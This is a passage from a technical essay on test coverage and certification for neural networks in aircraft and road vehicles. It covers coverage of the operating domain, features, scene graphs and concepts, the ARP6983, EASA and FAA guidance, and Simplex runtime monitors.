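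A neural network can contain the same kind of behaviour. But a single test can achieve full structural coverage of the network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, so an analyst will find no unexecuted code to question.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

Networks also have more unspecified behaviour than most programs. A programmer usually decides what a program does with unexpected input, such as returning an error message. A classification network assigns one of its labels to any input of the right size, so a digit recogniser given an image of the letter B still outputs a digit.

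The driving network in the RBT4DNN study outputs a steering angle and an acceleration for every image. Requirement S3 is that it accelerates if the light is green and no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in its lane. S3 has no exception for a pedestrian or a fallen tree. If one of these blocked the road, a network that drove into it would pass the test, and the suite would still have full requirements coverage.

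Missing requirements also cause accidents in ordinary software. Mavridou and colleagues cite the official report on NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, as an example of a requirement error that came to light only in operation. The investigators thought the unfolding landing legs had most likely triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software stored this false signal and later used it to shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres up. The software's requirements did not mention the false signal. Structural coverage would probably not have helped, because it measures how much of the existing code the tests execute, and the program lacked an instruction to discard the signal.

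A network can also learn an unintended shortcut, relying on something that only tends to accompany the right answer in the training data. If most trucks in the training photographs are on motorways, for example, the network may learn to recognise motorways instead of trucks. The driving network in the SeFaR experiments may have learned a shortcut, since it broke the rule against accelerating behind a close vehicle far more often when that vehicle was green than when it was blue. Perhaps it associated green with traffic lights. The requirement does not mention colour, so a single test with a blue vehicle would satisfy the test obligation.

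Researchers have proposed several ways to look for such gaps by measuring which kinds of input a test set contains.

### Covering the operating conditions

The most direct approach is to measure coverage of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA does not specify how to demonstrate such coverage. An earlier check by EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace combined only two properties, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and judged the spread of the data by eye.

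Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose a calculation instead. Engineers list the conditions as variables, merge closely related ones and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They then divide the range of each variable into bins. A combination of bins counts as covered if at least one record from a test falls into it:

coverage = covered combinations / relevant combinations

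The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, and the time to closest approach into 60. The system's previous advice can take nine values.

| Step | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 |
| Treat the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed as fixed | 192,000 |
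| Remove encounters that cannot become dangerous | 76,416 |
| Covered by existing test data | 2,001 |

The third step uses the aircraft's maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute. A near-collision means a vertical distance of 100 feet or less, so with τ seconds left, an encounter can become dangerous only if the current difference in altitude, in feet, is at most:

min(1500, 100 + 3200 · τ / 60)

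With 15 seconds left, for instance, the aircraft can close an 800-foot gap, so any gap above 900 feet is safe. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically.

The test data came from earlier simulations and contained 1.97 million records but covered only 2.6 per cent of the relevant combinations. This shows that a very large dataset can leave most of the operating conditions untested. The simulations had not been designed for coverage, so the figure is not an assessment of VerticalCAS. The method also lists the missing combinations, and testers can turn each one into a new scenario.

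However, the list depends on what the engineers leave out. The largest reduction came from fixing the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed. Stefani and colleagues fixed the first because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft, and the second because the other aircraft always flew level in their scenarios. A fault that appears only when the other aircraft climbs would therefore not show up as a gap in coverage.

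Excluding encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also risky when the concern is unintended behaviour. If the lower aircraft is descending, the encounter is harmless as long as the system gives sensible advice. But a faulty network could make it dangerous by telling that aircraft's pilot to climb, and the method would not require a test of that situation.

Different engineers can also describe the same domain differently. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defined the domain of a collision-avoidance task in more detail than others had, and the same tests could score differently on each version. If engineers leave out a condition, no coverage score will reveal the omission. Stefani and colleagues also stress that covering a combination shows only that it was tested, not that the network behaved correctly.

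### Covering combinations of features

The number of combinations grows so quickly that testers often cannot cover them all. In their 2018 paper on projection coverage, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka proposed a weaker criterion. The tester chooses a small number k, and the test set must contain every combination of values for every group of k features. Experts can also give a combination a weight, which sets the minimum number of examples it needs.

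If a road scene is described by five features, such as weather and lighting, with three possible values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 complete combinations. For k = 2, there are ten pairs of features with nine combinations of values each, or 90 in total, and one image covers ten of them. A test set that contains 72 of the 90 has 80 per cent coverage. The pedestrian study used covering arrays, which apply the same principle to generate tests.

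Covering every pair of values can take far fewer tests than covering every complete combination. The three VerticalCAS variables that still vary have 192,000 complete combinations before the harmless ones are removed, but 6,000 tests are enough to cover every pair of values.

Covering pairs of values could help find problems like the combined effect of lighting and traffic-light poles in the SeFaR tests, but it can miss a failure that needs three particular values at once. Every image also needs correct labels. Coverage does not show whether a feature is missing from the list, so if nobody lists the colour of the vehicle ahead, a test set can reach full coverage without any green vehicles.

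### Covering spatial arrangements

A list of features can record that an image contains a car and a bicycle, but not which is in front. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) introduced spatial semantic scene coverage to measure such differences. The method converts each camera image into a scene graph and puts images with the same graph in the same class, so a tester can see which arrangements a dataset contains and which from a test specification it lacks.

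For example, suppose a specification concerns one other vehicle, which can be in the left, middle or right lane, ahead or behind, and near or far. These relations give 12 possible graphs. If the images in a dataset produce nine of them, coverage is 75 per cent, however many images there are. With two interchangeable vehicles, there are 78 possible graphs.

In simulation experiments with camera-based driving systems, S3C distinguished between classes of failure-causing inputs better than existing techniques. It showed both potential and shortcomings on public datasets. The simulation result suggests that spatial relations are relevant to failures, but it does not show that a test set with full S3C coverage would find most failures.

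Other measures of a vehicle's surroundings have also given promising results. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines sensor readings with a calculation of where the vehicle could go next, given its current motion, to approximate the shape of the surroundings that could affect it. It then counts the distinct shapes. In a study of two vehicles in two simulators, this coverage correlated strongly and positively with the number of crashes found. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) found that its measures of a test suite's diversity and coverage correlated strongly with the number of bugs detected in simulation. These results are much better than most results for neuron coverage, although the studies used different systems and definitions of failure.

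The first of S3C's two main weaknesses is that its results depend on how much detail the graph contains. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, by Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, describes a graph generator for the CARLA simulator that lets users adjust the level of detail. A graph without colours puts green and blue vehicles in the same class, so it would hide the failures in the SeFaR tests. Adding colours would separate the vehicles but multiply the number of classes.

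The second weakness is the conversion from images to graphs. A simulator provides every object's position, but with real photographs, a scene-graph generator has to recognise the objects and estimate their positions. According to *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026), few openly available generators are easy to use for this, because the relations that matter differ from task to task. If the generator misses a cyclist, S3C puts the image in the wrong class, and the dataset can then appear to contain an arrangement that it lacks.

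### Covering concepts with a vision-language model

Mavridou and colleagues propose to avoid much of the labelling with SemaLens, a companion to their requirements assistant REACT. As in the rover example, a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well a text matches an image. It does this by turning both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and comparing them. For an image x, a feature f such as "fog" and a threshold t, the image covers the feature if:

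similarity(E(x), E(f)) > t

E stands for the embedding. Coverage could then be the share of listed features that at least one image covers. Mavridou and colleagues also suggest measuring statistically how well a dataset covers each feature.

This method examines only the images. In a second mode, SemaLens would also learn a mapping from the internal values of the network under test to CLIP's embeddings, so that an engineer could see which concepts the network appears to detect. If the network labels an image as a truck, the engineer could check whether it also detects "metallic" and "rectangular". If it detects "motorway" instead, it might have learned a shortcut. When the network gives a wrong label, the mapping could also help show whether it detected the wrong concepts or mislabelled the image despite detecting the right ones.

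Of the methods in this section, this mode comes closest to replacing the analyst who asks what an unexplained line of code is for. But Mavridou and colleagues published SemaLens as a research idea, without an evaluation. The mapping could also be inaccurate, and detecting a concept does not prove that the network used it to reach its answer.

Errors by the vision-language model can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose none of the 10,000 images in a test set shows fog, but the model wrongly detects fog in one image in a thousand. It would label about ten images as foggy, and fog would count as covered. A higher threshold would reduce such errors, but the model would then miss more images that do show fog. Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge that these models still have difficulty with complex spatial relations, so they may confuse a bicycle ahead of a car with one behind it. The model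 may also fail on the same kinds of images as the network under test, which would make the coverage score least reliable for the inputs that most need testing.

### Certification guidance for aircraft

Regulators and standards bodies have not adopted any of these measures as a direct replacement for structural coverage. They ask for evidence about the data, the training process and the performance of the finished model.

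The main international standard will be ARP6983/ED-324, which the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing through a joint committee, G-34/WG-114. It was still a draft in early December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the publication target, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents and worked applications due by June 2027.

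The draft groups one or more models and their data processing into a single unit called a machine-learning constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the planned process, in which engineers write requirements for the constituent, set quality criteria for its data, and divide the data into training, validation and test sets. They then verify the datasets and the trained model against their requirements, and check that the model performs as well on the aircraft's hardware as it did after training. DO-178C continues to apply to the software that runs the model, so engineers would still measure that software's structural coverage.

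The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It will also go no higher than level C, so the committee has postponed levels A and B, where DO-178C relies most heavily on structural coverage.

In the second edition of its concept paper on AI, from March 2024, EASA asks for complete and representative data, tests on independent data, and evidence that the model is stable under small changes to its input. It also asks developers to quantify how well performance should carry over to new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects additional safety measures when engineers cannot fully explain how a model works, and it will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B.

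The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft third edition of the concept paper, which extends it to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, where a system may operate with little or no human intervention.

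The United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. In one, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the function is only level D, for which DO-178C requires no structural coverage. The case shows that approval is possible, but it provides little evidence about functions whose failure could be dangerous.

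Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA considers the draft standard too focused on the development process and not enough on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for things such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to input changes and the completeness of its data, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

The agency defines unintended behaviour as what a model does with inputs from outside its operational design domain. This is narrower than the unspecified behaviour discussed in this section. A green car on an ordinary road is inside a driving system's domain, so an applicant would have to find failures on green cars when testing the model's performance. An average over all the test data could easily hide these failures if green cars are rare.

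### Certification guidance for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles throughout its development and use. Arief and colleagues describe it as one of several standards that require developers to argue that a system is safe and provide traceable evidence. The argument could include coverage of requirements and operating conditions, but the developer would have to explain why that coverage is enough for the system.

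SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (J3321, March 2026) gives more detailed, non-binding guidance on general methods for checking AI components. In mid-2026, a United Nations group on AI in vehicles had an unfinished draft of a reference document and asked for an extension until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*.

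### Whether testing and data are enough

The standards committee and its critics disagree about how much assurance can come from work done before deployment. The committee's presentation treats a deployed model as software that either meets its requirements and qualifies for use or does not, and it describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On this view, good requirements, representative data and a careful process can provide enough confidence, at least for functions whose failure would not be severe.

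This position fits the way the aviation industry already certifies software, and it gives developers a definite list of work. A model that no longer changes is also easier to assess than one that keeps learning. But the argument depends on the requirements and data being complete, and even a large test set can miss a rare shortcut.

Zheng and colleagues argued in October 2026 that tests based mainly on a model's accuracy, varied inputs or neuron coverage provide limited evidence of a system's safety. They want developers to limit what a learned component can do. They propose a Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller normally drives the vehicle or flies the aircraft while a monitor checks its behaviour against explicit safety rules. If the controller is about to break a rule, the monitor blocks the action or hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified to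 be safe. Learned components would also report when their outputs are uncertain or when they are operating outside their intended conditions.

The strength of this approach is that the monitor does not depend on why the learned component went wrong. A rule that the vehicle must always be able to stop before an obstacle applies equally to a green car and a fallen tree, so nobody has to predict that the network will respond badly to either one.

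But monitoring has gaps too. Someone still has to write the safety rules, and a monitor can't enforce a missing rule, just as a test suite derived from requirements doesn't check a missing requirement. The monitor also needs reliable information. If its only data about obstacles comes from the network that overlooked the pedestrian, it won't trigger the brakes. A separate sensor such as lidar helps, but it can also fail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the explicit world model their monitors use.

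The fallback must also be safe in the situation where it takes over. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash. If the monitor intervenes too readily, the system becomes unusable or creates new dangers. If it intervenes too late, the fallback may no longer be able to prevent an accident. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor, the fallback and the switch to the fallback, as well as the network.

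The two sides are closer in practice than in argument. The draft standard excludes the most critical functions, so it does not rely on testing alone, and EASA's first proposal covers only systems that assist people or work with them. The network's authority is already limited when a pilot can ignore the altitude it recommends. That safeguard weakens as systems approach EASA's Level 3, where no person may be available to reject a bad answer, and the case for an automatic monitor becomes much stronger.
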